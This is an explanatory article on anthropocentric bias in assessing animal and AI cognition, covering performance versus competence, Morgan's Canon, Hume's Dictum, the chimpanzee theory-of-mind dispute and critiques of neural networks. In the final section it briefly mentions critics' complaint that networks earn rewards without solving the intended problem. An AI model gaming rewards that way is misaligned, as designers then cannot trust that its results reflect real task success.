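# Anthropocentric bias and anthropofabulation in judging machine cognition

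## Performance, competence and the two ways to misjudge a machine

Anthropocentric bias is judging a non-human system by human standards without justification. The problem first arose in research on animal minds, where psychologists must decide how much reasoning or understanding to credit to a crow or a chimpanzee. It now also arises for artificial intelligence, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

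In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for one form of anthropocentric bias, in which people measure other minds against an exaggerated picture of the human mind. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two more forms: taking every failure on a test as proof that an ability is missing, and refusing to count a success because the machine reached it in a non-human way. All three lead people to underrate machines. The opposite error, crediting a machine with human qualities on thin evidence, is better known, and part of the dispute is whether precautions against it have encouraged people to underrate machines.

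### Performance and competence

Psychologists separate what a creature does from what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines it in the usual way. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is how the system uses that knowledge when something prompts it to show what it knows. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker easily follows a sentence about a dog that bit a cat, but may struggle when several such clauses are nested, because the sentence exceeds their working memory even though their grammar is intact. Someone with no Mandarin, by contrast, cannot follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the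 knowledge itself.

The distinction between performance and competence has changed what psychologists believe about other minds. Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping their favourite toys doesn't show that they don't know unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, which only require looking. The infants stared measurably longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, because they had expected the floating object to fall.

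The same precaution can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax. Firestone calls tests of this kind "species-fair". They remove obstacles that only one party faces, so researchers can see whether a difference remains.

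A critic can object that the distinction between performance and competence is anthropomorphic when applied to machines, because it relies on the word "knowledge" and so presupposes something that only people have. Millière and Rathkopf answer this objection by restating the distinction without the word. They define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches a normative standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

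Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A student who cheats in an examination can get full marks without being able to solve the problems, while a student who can solve them all may panic and fail. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. It means that we cannot conclude that someone is competent from a good result, or incompetent from a bad one.

The restatement shifts much of the difficulty to deciding what counts as "ideal conditions". People agree that the anxious student can fairly be given a quiet room but not a sheet of answers. We have no comparable shared understanding for machines, and an evaluator who supplies enough help can get a correct answer out of almost anything. Anyone who claims that a machine failed despite being competent therefore needs to explain which conditions were less than ideal, and why improving them would not amount to doing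 the work for it.

### How a language model produces an answer

Such an account depends on how the machine works. A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software selects one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A single run from text to probabilities is called a "forward pass". The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings, at first to make the model's predictions fit an enormous quantity of human writing.

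An evaluator can test a model by asking it a question and reading the reply, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical one. The two methods sometimes give different results.

A model's performance also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. One forward pass takes the text through a fixed number of processing layers, and Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit because every token already written feeds into the next pass. Similarly, a student who cannot do a sum mentally may succeed with pen and paper. Researchers call the written steps a "chain of thought", and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains before they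 answer. The computation a trained model is allowed while answering is called test-time computation, and an evaluator can often raise or lower it.

Many current systems are more than a bare model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that composes the model's instructions, calls external tools, keeps track of progress and runs the model in a loop. A test score for such an agent measures the model and harness together, so an evaluator has to say which of them the verdict is about.

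### Anthropomorphism, anthropocentrism and anthropodenial

Buckner introduced the term anthropofabulation in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, a 2013 paper on animal minds. The paper defines anthropomorphic bias as the tendency to attribute human characteristics to non-human entities on insufficient or superficial evidence. Someone who credits a chimpanzee with planning after careful experiments therefore does not show this bias, even though planning is a human characteristic.

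In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), the primatologist Frans de Waal traces the complaint about anthropomorphism to the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes. Xenophanes objected to Homer's human-like gods and remarked that horses, if they could draw, would draw their gods as horses. De Waal found no word for the opposite mistake, so he coined "anthropodenial" to mean blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of people.

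De Waal's main example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, since keepers had used a stuffed toy to train her in parental skills. De Waal replied that nobody looks for such explanations when a person rescues a dog hit by a car, even though the rescuer might have grown up around a kennel.

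The complaint about uneven scrutiny also applies to machines, but de Waal's argument from kinship does not. He reasons that when two closely related species act alike, their mental processes are probably alike too. A language model shares no ancestor with its users, and it learned to produce human-sounding text by training on human text, so similar output is weaker evidence of similar processes.

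Anthropocentric bias concerns the standard used to judge cognition, and Buckner finds three forms of it in animal research. Methodological anthropocentrism is testing animals on tasks at which humans excel, without regard to the animals' own abilities or way of life. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the view that an animal is intelligent or interesting only if it behaves as people do. Semantic anthropocentrism is narrowing the definition of a vague psychological term, such as "theory of mind" (the ability to represent what others see, want or believe), until only human-level ability satisfies it. Anthropofabulation combines this third form with an inflated idea of what humans ordinarily do. In their work on language models, Millière and Rathkopf also count it as anthropocentric bias to refuse to accept that a genuine competence might differ in substance from the human one.

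An evaluator can make both kinds of error in a single judgment. They might test a model with a professional exam written for people, a human standard that may not suit it. If the model passes, they might then credit it with everything a person who passes usually has. Someone wary of anthropomorphism can therefore still be anthropocentric, and vice versa.

### Morgan's Canon

The best-known safeguard against anthropomorphism is Morgan's Canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one "lower in the psychological scale" can explain it. For example, Morgan's dog had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had first done this by accident and gradually learned to repeat it, without understanding latches. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, points out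 that Morgan's 1903 revision required the lower explanation to account for the action "fairly", and that Morgan expressly allowed higher processes where independent evidence showed that the animal had them. Morgan also did not consider simplicity a mark of truth, although according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science the dominant interpretation today treats the Canon as a preference for simple explanations.

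Researchers apply Morgan's Canon in a weak and a strong sense. On the weak reading, which Buckner adopts, a researcher should stay agnostic when either a higher or a lower process could explain a result. On the strong reading, the researcher should assume the lower process until somebody shows that only the higher one can explain the result. Morgan wavered between withholding judgment and endorsing the lower account, as Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon*. For a language model, the lower explanation is usually that it has matched patterns in its training text. An evaluator who follows the weak reading should therefore look for a test that could separate pattern-matching from reasoning, while one who follows the strong reading can conclude without such a test that the model does not reason.

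Fitzpatrick objects that the strong reading draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. If the worry is that people over-attribute intelligence, neutrality is enough to correct that, while defaulting to the lower explanation makes under-attribution more likely. That default can also discourage discovery. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is, and a lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, was available throughout.

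Fitzpatrick also rejects the weaker rule when it puts the burden of proof only on those who propose higher processes. His replacement, "Evidentialism", permits endorsing an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over its rivals. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's own argument as sound given two of his assumptions: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Both assumptions are about organisms, and the second is about natural selection, so even a successful defence of this kind would not by itself justify favouring lower explanations of machine behaviour by default.

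### A distinction applied in one direction

Psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence both to question people's successes and to excuse their failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers studying language models use it almost exclusively to question successes. If a model passes a test, these researchers suggest that it may have memorized the answers, but if it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf regard this difference in treatment as a sign of anthropocentric bias unless someone can justify it.

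They offer this as an impression and do not count papers, but others have noticed something similar. Firestone wrote in 2020 that the distinction almost never appeared in scientific comparisons of humans and machines, and that the neglected case was a machine that performs differently from people despite a similar underlying competence. Buckner's draft *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI researchers have thought a lot about how to interpret machines' scores but have given very little critical thought to the human scores used for comparison.

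Millière and Rathkopf suspect that anthropocentric bias is a well-meant overcorrection for anthropomorphism, which may well be the more irresponsible of the two biases. As an example of the effort to restrain anthropomorphism, they cite the linguist Emily Bender, who answered a *New York Times Magazine* article about OpenAI with an essay urging readers to resist being impressed.

The Inframethodology blog post *Performance and Competence* relays a possible justification for the unequal treatment from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argues that a person who can do one sophisticated task can probably do many others, while a machine that can do the same task may be able to do nothing else of the kind. This is a good reason for one half of the unequal treatment, asking for more evidence after a machine succeeds, but not for the other half, asking for less after it fails.

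### Three stages of a judgment

Millière and Rathkopf have renamed the two errors they describe. The 2024 version of their paper called them Type-I and Type-II, which could be confusing because those terms mean false positives and false negatives in statistics, whereas both of these errors wrongly deny that a machine has an ability. The version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 calls them "auxiliary oversight" and "mechanistic chauvinism". Anthropofabulation is an error in setting the standard for a machine, auxiliary oversight is an error in running the test, and mechanistic chauvinism is an error in interpreting the result.

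An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model can add must first decide what counts as being able to add. If the evaluator requires the model to get every twenty-digit sum right, on the assumption that people always do, that is anthropofabulation.

If a model has to answer addition problems immediately, with no written working, that restriction may cause it to make errors even if it can add. An evaluator who takes those errors as proof that the model cannot add is making the mistake called auxiliary oversight.

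Suppose that the model adds correctly, even for sums that were not in its training text, but researchers examine its internal computations and find a method quite unlike the one taught in schools. An evaluator who denies that the model can add for that reason alone commits mechanistic chauvinism. The denial would be justified if the method were a giant table of memorized sums, because a table has no answer for a sum it does not contain.

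## Anthropofabulation: measuring others against an idealized human

To test whether an animal has an ability, researchers must first decide what would count as having it. Buckner thinks much research on animal minds goes wrong at this step. He makes his case using one dispute, over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning that they keep track of what others see, want or believe. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked this question in the title of a 1978 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* traces the systematic experimental study of animal social cognition back to that article. According to Buckner, three decades of experiments only deepened the disagreement.

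### What the chimpanzees did

The best-known sceptic is the psychologist Daniel Povinelli. In the 1990s he and Timothy Eddy let seven young chimpanzees beg for food from either of two caretakers, only one of whom could see them. Povinelli (2020) recalls in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* that the animals immediately chose a caretaker who faced them over one who faced away. But when both caretakers faced them, one with a blindfold over the eyes and the other with one over the mouth, they begged from the two equally often. They learned to choose correctly, typically within 4 to 20 trials. The way this learning carried over from one condition to the next persuaded Povinelli that the chimpanzees were using postures, faces and eyes to predict who would hand over food, without understanding seeing.

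A 2000 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues suggested the opposite. A subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one visible to both animals and the other only to the subordinate. *Vicarious representation* (2020) reports that the subordinate strongly preferred the piece the dominant could not see, and that later researchers replicated this with sufficient controls. Povinelli is less impressed, noting that even the original team had to work hard to find how far apart the pieces had to be for the effect to become reliable.

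When Buckner wrote in 2013, both camps accepted that, in general, chimpanzees had some success at responding to what others see when competing but mostly failed when they had to cooperate. They disagreed about whether this counted as a theory of mind. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, whom *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes, answered Premack and Woodruff's question with "a definite yes" on a broad construal of "theory of mind" and a probable no on a narrow one that requires understanding false beliefs. Derek Penn and Povinelli hold that a creature has a theory of mind only if it can explicitly represent a mental state and reason about its effects across very different situations. On their view, a skill that appears only in contests over food is at most a precursor.

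*Vicarious representation* finds just one point of consensus in this literature, that chimpanzees have a theory of mind on some interpretations of the phrase and lack it on others. Buckner concludes that more or better experiments cannot settle the matter by themselves. He also thinks the dispute is more than verbal, because some definitions support fruitful research and others don't.

### The charge and the denial

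Povinelli has himself attacked anthropocentrism, so Buckner has to specify which kind he is accusing Povinelli of. Povinelli condemns the methodological and evaluative kinds, and in 2004 he urged his colleagues to stop seeing chimpanzees as "smaller, duller, less talkative versions" of people.

Someone free of both faults can still be guilty of semantic anthropocentrism. They might design every test around chimpanzee life and value chimpanzees for their own sake, yet define "theory of mind" so narrowly that only humans qualify. Buckner compares the term to "bald", which has no exact cutoff in number of hairs. People who have just been thinking of Patrick Stewart will set the cutoff lower than those thinking of Cher. Similarly, researchers who have just been thinking of humans may set the cutoff for a vague psychological term at the human level without noticing that they have made a choice.

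Tomasello and others had accused Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk of treating theory of mind as something a species either has or lacks. Povinelli and Vonk replied in 2004 that they had always treated it as a matter of degree, since different species might represent different mental states.

Buckner accepts half of this reply. A creature might represent what others see without representing what they believe, and Povinelli would accept a robust grasp of seeing alone as a theory of mind. But a creature might also represent seeing well in some situations and badly in others, and Buckner argues that Povinelli makes no allowance for such differences of degree. Povinelli admits that humans and animals alike only approximate the ideal, yet he requires a level of abstraction and generality that only the best human performance reaches.

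### How reliable must a representation be?

Penn and Povinelli tried to make their standard precise by defining an "ms" state as a state in one animal that carries information about another animal's mental state. A subordinate's ms state for anger, for instance, would be active when the dominant animal is angry and inactive otherwise. They decline to give a general theory of representation, but propose as a stopgap that a state counts as an ms state if it varies with the other animal's mental state "in a generally reliable manner".

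Buckner objects that this phrase is as vague as "theory of mind" was. It can't require perfect reliability, since most philosophers agree that a state that could never be mistaken would not represent anything. So someone has to choose how reliable the state must be, and over how many kinds of situation. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from uncertain evidence, shows why more reliable is not always better, and why an animal with a poor anger-detector need not have a poor grasp of anger.

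Suppose that a subordinate meets a dominant 1,000 times, and that the dominant is angry 50 of those times. Each time the subordinate runs away, it suffers 1 unit of harm from lost feeding time. Each time it stays near an angry dominant, it suffers 100 units from injuries. A strict detector triggers flight only at bared teeth, while a jumpy one triggers it at any stare or bristling hair.

| | Strict detector | Jumpy detector |
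|---|---|---|
| Hits (angry, animal flees) | 30 | 49 |
| Misses (angry, animal stays) | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms (calm, animal flees) | 10 | 400 |
| Correct rejections (calm, animal stays) | 940 | 550 |
| Correct responses in 1,000 | 970 | 599 |
| Cost of fleeing | 40 | 449 |
| Cost of misses | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total cost | 2,040 | 549 |

The strict detector is right 97% of the time and the jumpy one about 60% of the time. When the jumpy detector goes off, the dominant is calm in eight cases out of nine. Yet the animal with the jumpy detector loses about a quarter as much as the animal with the strict one. With these error rates, it does better whenever a miss is more than about 22 times as harmful as a flight. Evolution or learning could therefore give an animal an unreliable detector because it suits the animal's circumstances better, and an experimenter who measured only reliability would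 mistake this for poor cognition.

The example counts against using reliability as a measure of ability, but it doesn't settle what the jumpy detector represents. A sceptic can still say that it represents only stares and bristling hair, not anger.

### From ms to ms++

Buckner extends the notation to distinguish three levels of reliability. Plain "ms" is the default, a vague level of reliability, "ms+" is the reliability of typical human performance, and "ms++" is that of the highest ranges of human performance. Insisting on ms+ is semantic anthropocentrism, which he allows might be defensible because some of these terms originated in human psychology. Anthropofabulation is insisting on ms++ on the assumption that people normally perform at that level.

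Buckner's main evidence comes from Povinelli's concessions. In a 2012 article with the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, Povinelli granted that people do not rely on this ability "most of the time in regard to our everyday interactions with others". A year earlier he had written that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". Buckner thinks this is because we can usually learn what we need to about other people directly from their faces, their movements and the situation, so reasoning about their hidden mental states would be redundant.

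Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people overrate their own reasoning. People give carefully reasoned justifications for things they did on a whim or because of the circumstances. They misremember details, sometimes remember events that never happened, and are overconfident in their abilities even when the evidence is against them. In an analysis of dozens of studies, Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson found that people are more likely to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires, and other people's by background, personality and context. People can easily apply the same double standard when they compare themselves with chimpanzees, attributing human behaviour to reasoning and treating the ape's as a mere reaction.

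This research describes people in general, and Buckner concedes that some writers have read too much into it. He also concedes that Penn and Povinelli do not fit the pattern neatly, because they repeatedly warn their colleagues against trusting intuitions about how our own theory of mind works. But he thinks they have not examined the further assumption that a "genuine" theory of mind must match the flattering picture we get from those intuitions.

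But Povinelli's concessions prove less than they first seem to. Most adults rarely do long division, but most of them can, and a definition of a competence should count abilities that people seldom use. Penn and Povinelli also illustrate their standard with tests that they expect human children to pass by about the age of five, so it doesn't seem to demand exceptional ability. Buckner points out that nobody has run many of these tests, so their expectation is partly conjecture. Still, the standard is exaggerated only if ordinary people would do badly at the ability when they needed it, and the concessions show only that they rarely need it.

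The same pattern appears in disputes about metacognition and episodic memory in animals. Some sceptics define metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states, so that sensitivity to the strength of one's beliefs is not enough. Peter Carruthers, who takes this line, accepts that such sensitivity could also explain most of the evidence for metacognition in people. Sceptics about episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, require the conscious replaying of an experience, although human remembering is largely reconstruction and often invention. Buckner later extended the diagnosis to complaints about neural networks.

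### Judging rival definitions by scope and power

A definition that covers only rare moments of human life might still be the best one available. Buckner would decide by comparing the scope and power of rival definitions. Scope is the number of cases a term applies to, and power is how many generalizations follow from applying it and how much they explain.

The strict definition requires a creature to reason abstractly about mental states in every kind of situation. It has considerable power because it separates people cleanly from apes and might help explain why only people have language, a complex cultural heritage and political intrigue. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) observe that nearly everyone sees something uniquely human in how we represent and reason about mental states, and the strict definition may capture what that is. But its scope is small, because it explains little about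 how apes deal with one another, or how people do for most of the day.

A looser definition, which requires success in only a limited range of situations, includes more of both. It suits researchers who want to know which pressures, such as life in a large dominance hierarchy, favour social understanding, or who want an animal model for a human disorder.

Sceptics can reply that the looser definition has no power, because the experiments behind it cannot distinguish a genuine theory of mind from behaviour that only looks like one. Buckner answers that this objection assumes what it should prove, since the experiments fail to detect a "genuine" theory of mind only if "genuine" already has the strict meaning. He adds that "behaviour-reading", the sceptics' own label for what chimpanzees do, is so flexible that it could explain almost any result after the fact.

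Buckner only outlines his test, without listing the generalizations that each definition supports or saying how to weigh scope against power. A researcher who studies what makes humans unique has a good reason to prefer the strict definition. Buckner's argument works more narrowly, against sceptics who treat that definition as the only scientific choice and then use it to declare other people's claims false. He grants that anthropofabulation can lead to true conclusions. Like anthropomorphism, it is a fault because it lets people reach conclusions on too little evidence.

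### Hume's Dictum

Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume complained that philosophers explain the mind by supposing a "subtility and refinement of thought" beyond the capacity of animals and "even of children and the common people in our own species". He meant rationalists such as Descartes, who credited people with elaborate powers of reason and considered animals machines. Hume's rule was that a hypothesis about a mental operation "common to men and beasts" must apply to both.

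One objection is that the Dictum begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether apes and people share a theory of mind. Buckner therefore restricts it to abilities that humans and animals might share within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. He sets those bounds by what everyone who understands a term agrees on. For theory of mind, they might agree that it lets its owner predict or explain what others do, that humans excel at it, that autistic people typically have difficulty with it, and that it works by representing the mental states of others. The Dictum applies if some reasonable, more precise definition would cover both people and animals without contradicting this shared description.

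The Dictum also requires criteria that apply fairly to both parties. Researchers should avoid tests that depend on speech unless speech is part of the ability, and should give animals as much relevant experience as the humans they are compared with. In 2007 the primatologist Christophe Boesch reviewed the comparative experiments on theory of mind and found that nearly all of them fell short of this standard. They compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. Unlike the chimpanzees, the humans worked with members of their own species. Children often had a parent nearby and handled familiar materials, while the apes had neither advantage. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, repeats de Waal's remark that such experiments test only the ape's theory of the human mind. Buckner thinks anthropofabulation makes these differences easy to overlook, because anyone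 who assumes that people have a general-purpose theory of mind that works everywhere will not expect a parent's presence to matter.

A fair comparison also requires scrutiny of the evidence about people. Memory researchers often ask volunteers whether they "remember" an event or just "know" that it happened, and accept "remember" as a sign that the person is reliving it. But people who confabulate also report a feeling of remembering things that never occurred. Buckner thinks researchers should treat such answers as behaviour that needs explaining, and be as suspicious of them as they are of an ape's gestures.

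Finally, ordinary people and children must be able to meet the criterion. This requirement rules out ms++, but it doesn't specify the children's age. Apes almost certainly share whatever theory of mind six-month-old infants have, but not that of twenty-year-olds. Buckner sees no general answer. He suggests looking at children who haven't yet had learning and cultural support that would be hard to give an animal, because an advantage that appears later may come from upbringing instead of a special human mechanism. A 2008 study by Megan Bulloch and colleagues supports him. It reported that chimpanzees passed some of the tasks that Povinelli and Eddy's animals had failed, and suggested that longer experience with human collaborators had helped them. Researchers who want different answers can still use Buckner's heuristic to defend different ages.

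Boesch (2020) criticizes Povinelli for basing his whole argument on one specific definition of cognition and for assuming that all members of a species develop much the same abilities, regardless of upbringing.

Hume's Dictum allows talk of exceptional human abilities, though sceptics may worry that it doesn't. Anyone can coin a new term for them or add a modifier to an old one, as Buckner does with his plus signs. Similarly, a chemist can distinguish the isotopes of carbon without having to say which is the genuine carbon. The Dictum counts against taking a word that others use for a common ability and reserving it for the exceptional version.

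### Whether the Dictum contradicts Morgan's Canon

Morgan's Canon is a caution against crediting animals with higher processes, and Hume's Dictum is a caution against holding them to standards they could never meet. The two conflict on the strong reading of the Canon. When chimpanzees fail a demanding test, a researcher following the Canon would conclude that they lack the ability, while one following the Dictum would ask whether the test was too demanding. Buckner argues that on the weaker reading, researchers use the Dictum first to choose a fair criterion and then use the Canon to check whether the results satisfy it. Morgan himself warned that anyone who interprets animals must learn to see their own mind at levels well below its most reflective.

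Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, supports the peaceful reading of Morgan's Canon. A Quaker gun is a log that soldiers paint to look like a cannon, which makes an enemy hesitate without harming anyone. Curry thinks Morgan meant his Canon to work this way, so that researchers would consider less mentalistic explanations before accepting a richer one. He blames the harm that followed on Morgan's separate belief that minds form a single ladder with the human mind at the top. Anyone who believes this can understand an animal mind only as a human mind with parts missing. Without that belief, the Canon leaves room for minds that are sophisticated and unlike ours.

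Scotto is more critical of the Canon because she looks at how people have used it in practice. They have applied it to animals but not to humans, whom they also credit with idealized powers, and each habit reinforces the other. She sums up the result as behaviourism for animals and intellectualism for humans. If she is right, a researcher can follow the Canon strictly and still make biased comparisons. The remedy is to ask whether a simpler process would explain human behaviour too.

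### The sceptics' best case

Povinelli's argument about what an animal represents does not depend on how strict a standard the animal is held to, and he thinks it defeats every experiment so far. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had already explained why people so readily assume that chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Humans naturally treat certain behaviour as a sign that whoever produces it also thinks about minds, so a chimpanzee that behaves this way seems to do so too.

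Povinelli calls his argument the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. In one kind of experiment, a chimpanzee avoids food that its rival can see. To work out that the rival sees the food, the chimpanzee must first register facts it can perceive, such as where the rival's eyes point and whether anything stands in between. From these facts and what it has learned about how rivals behave, it can already predict that the rival will go for the food. Thinking that the rival *sees* the food adds nothing to the prediction. We would therefore expect every success in such experiments even from an animal that never thinks about seeing. Povinelli stresses that he is not returning to behaviourism, because he credits chimpanzees with abstract, lasting representations of the things and events around them.

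A 2019 experiment by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues challenged the argument. They first let great apes explore a curtain that was see-through from close up for one group and opaque for another. The apes then watched a person stand behind the curtain while someone hid an object, and the experimenters recorded where the apes looked in anticipation of the person's next move. The curtain looked the same to both groups from a distance, so the apes could know only from their own earlier experience whether the person had been able to see. Kano's team concluded that the apes had used this experience to attribute perception to someone else.

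Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, reject the conclusion. They argue that an ape in the see-through group need only have learned that the curtain does not block the line between a person and an object. They imagine an empty picture frame in place of the curtain. The ape learns that the frame blocks nothing, then watches it turn edge-on, which hides the opening. A person stands on one side and a banana is on the other. The ape could know that nothing separates the two without having any idea what seeing is.

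Their alternative fits the results, but it requires the ape to remember a property of the curtain that it cannot perceive at the time, and to apply what it learned from its own case to another individual. It is unclear how sophisticated behaviour-reading can get before it becomes a simple form of mind-reading. In a related experiment, by contrast, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs failed to draw the inference.

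Other sceptics have tried to design a test that would satisfy them, with little success. In 2005, Andrews argued in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk recommended was open to their own criticism. Robert Lurz found similar faults in several such tests and designed a replacement, which Buckner examines in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. Two chimpanzees learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. Only the subordinate learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. Lurz predicts that a subordinate with a theory of mind will take a real banana from behind the red screen, because it realizes that the dominant will mistake it for a fake. Buckner replies that the subordinate might just have learned that yellow things behind red screens lead to the same behaviour as orange things in the open. Lurz's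 test also sets a strange standard for theory of mind, since people rarely need to work out which optical illusion someone else is experiencing.

After so many failures, Buckner suspects that the fault lies in the sceptics' demand. We detect cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, so a horse in a cow costume, with recorded mooing and the right smell, would fool us. By Povinelli's reasoning, one could say that we never think about cows, only about cow-like appearances. Hardly anyone would accept this, so there must be some condition under which a creature thinks about the thing itself and not just the evidence for it. Sceptics need to explain what that condition is, but Buckner complains that they have never tied their arguments to a specific theory of representation.

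His own proposal, which he adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, focuses on learning. A creature represents seeing, and not just the direction of someone's eyes, if it tends to pick up new signs of seeing, picks them up because they indicate seeing, and combines them with the old ones in at least some new situations. It can meet this criterion even if it makes mistakes and never masters some signs. The chimpanzees in Povinelli's begging experiments learned new cues quickly, which counts in their favour, but Povinelli's results on transfer suggest that they did not combine those cues as signs of seeing.

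Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, look for a criterion that both sides could accept. They do not use the false-belief test, the usual benchmark for children, because its clearest versions rely on language and it concerns belief, while the dispute is about seeing. The closest they find to common ground is the psychologist Andrew Whiten's suggestion that if an animal responds in the same way to many different-looking situations in which a rival can see the food, we may posit an "intervening variable" inside the animal that links them.

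Researchers have also reported that great apes pass false-belief tests. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes an experiment in which great apes passed a test developed for infants who cannot yet speak, by looking ahead to where a person would search. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), the apes succeeded while helping someone, which weakens the old generalization that they succeed only in competition. These results weaken Call and Tomasello's tentative "no" on the narrow definition. They do not answer Povinelli's argument, which applies to any test of this type, whatever the result.

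Povinelli does think that such tests might show that animals *lack* higher-order thought. He reasons that some results could come from a mind with or without it, but that others would be expected only from a mind without it. One example is a consistent failure to transfer what an animal has learned to problems that look different but work the same way. This is logically consistent, but in practice it means that an experiment can provide evidence against higher-order thought in chimpanzees but never evidence for it. It also requires the experimenter to know how a creature with higher-order thoughts would behave in the same situation. Humans are the only model available, and Povinelli admits that he and his colleagues were "generally flying blind" when it came to humans.

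## Four complaints about neural networks, tested against how people actually do

Critics who say that a machine learns or decides unlike a person need to know how people learn and decide. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that they often rely on an idealized picture of people, an error he calls anthropofabulation. He answers four complaints about deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple units that pass signals along adjustable connections. Critics say that these networks need far too much data, that small changes to an image make them misclassify it, that nobody can explain their decisions, and that they earn rewards without solving the problem their designers had in mind.

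Buckner wrote about networks that recognize images or play games, and deliberately left out language. Most of the debate today is about language models, so it matters whether his rebuttals also apply to them.

### Data hunger

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from more than 160,000 games between strong human players and then played over 100 million games against versions of itself. Buckner estimates that Lee could have played at most 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo had at least 2,000 times as much practice. Critics contrast this with human "one-shot learning". Brenden Lake and colleagues, for example, argued that people can learn to recognize and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once.

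Buckner replies that critics undercount people's experience. If an infant plays with a new toy for ten minutes, people would normally count that as one example. But studies of motion pictures suggest that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, because a slower sequence no longer looks like continuous motion. At that rate, the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and can make up new ones from old parts. Recordings from rats' brain cells show that sleeping rats mentally explore maze routes they never took when awake. Buckner therefore counts the ten minutes as "tens of thousands" of examples, which requires the brain to replay each view only a few times.

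This count's weak point is that views of the toy a twelfth of a second apart are almost identical. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) give the count some support in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*. They analysed head-camera images from 14 infants at 87 mealtimes and found that a single object, such as the infant's own cup, made up on average 48% of an infant's views of that kind of object. They then trained image classifiers from scratch on equal numbers of pictures, either spread evenly over the available objects or concentrated on varied views of a few. Classifiers trained on the concentrated sets were slightly better at recognising objects they had never seen. A new view of a familiar cup can therefore teach a learner about as much as a view of a new cup. But these training pictures showed objects from random angles or in separate photographs, so the result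 supports counting distinct views without showing how much a learner gains from seeing an object a twelfth of a second later.

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) asked 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults to identify objects in briefly shown pictures, many of them distorted or covered in speckles. Even the 4-to-6-year-olds handled the distortions better than networks trained on the standard set of 1.3 million images. Only one network did about as well as the 13-to-15-year-olds for its amount of practice, and it had processed 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. The researchers estimated that those teenagers had fixed their eyes on something 779 million times in their lives, so the network needed roughly ten times as much practice.

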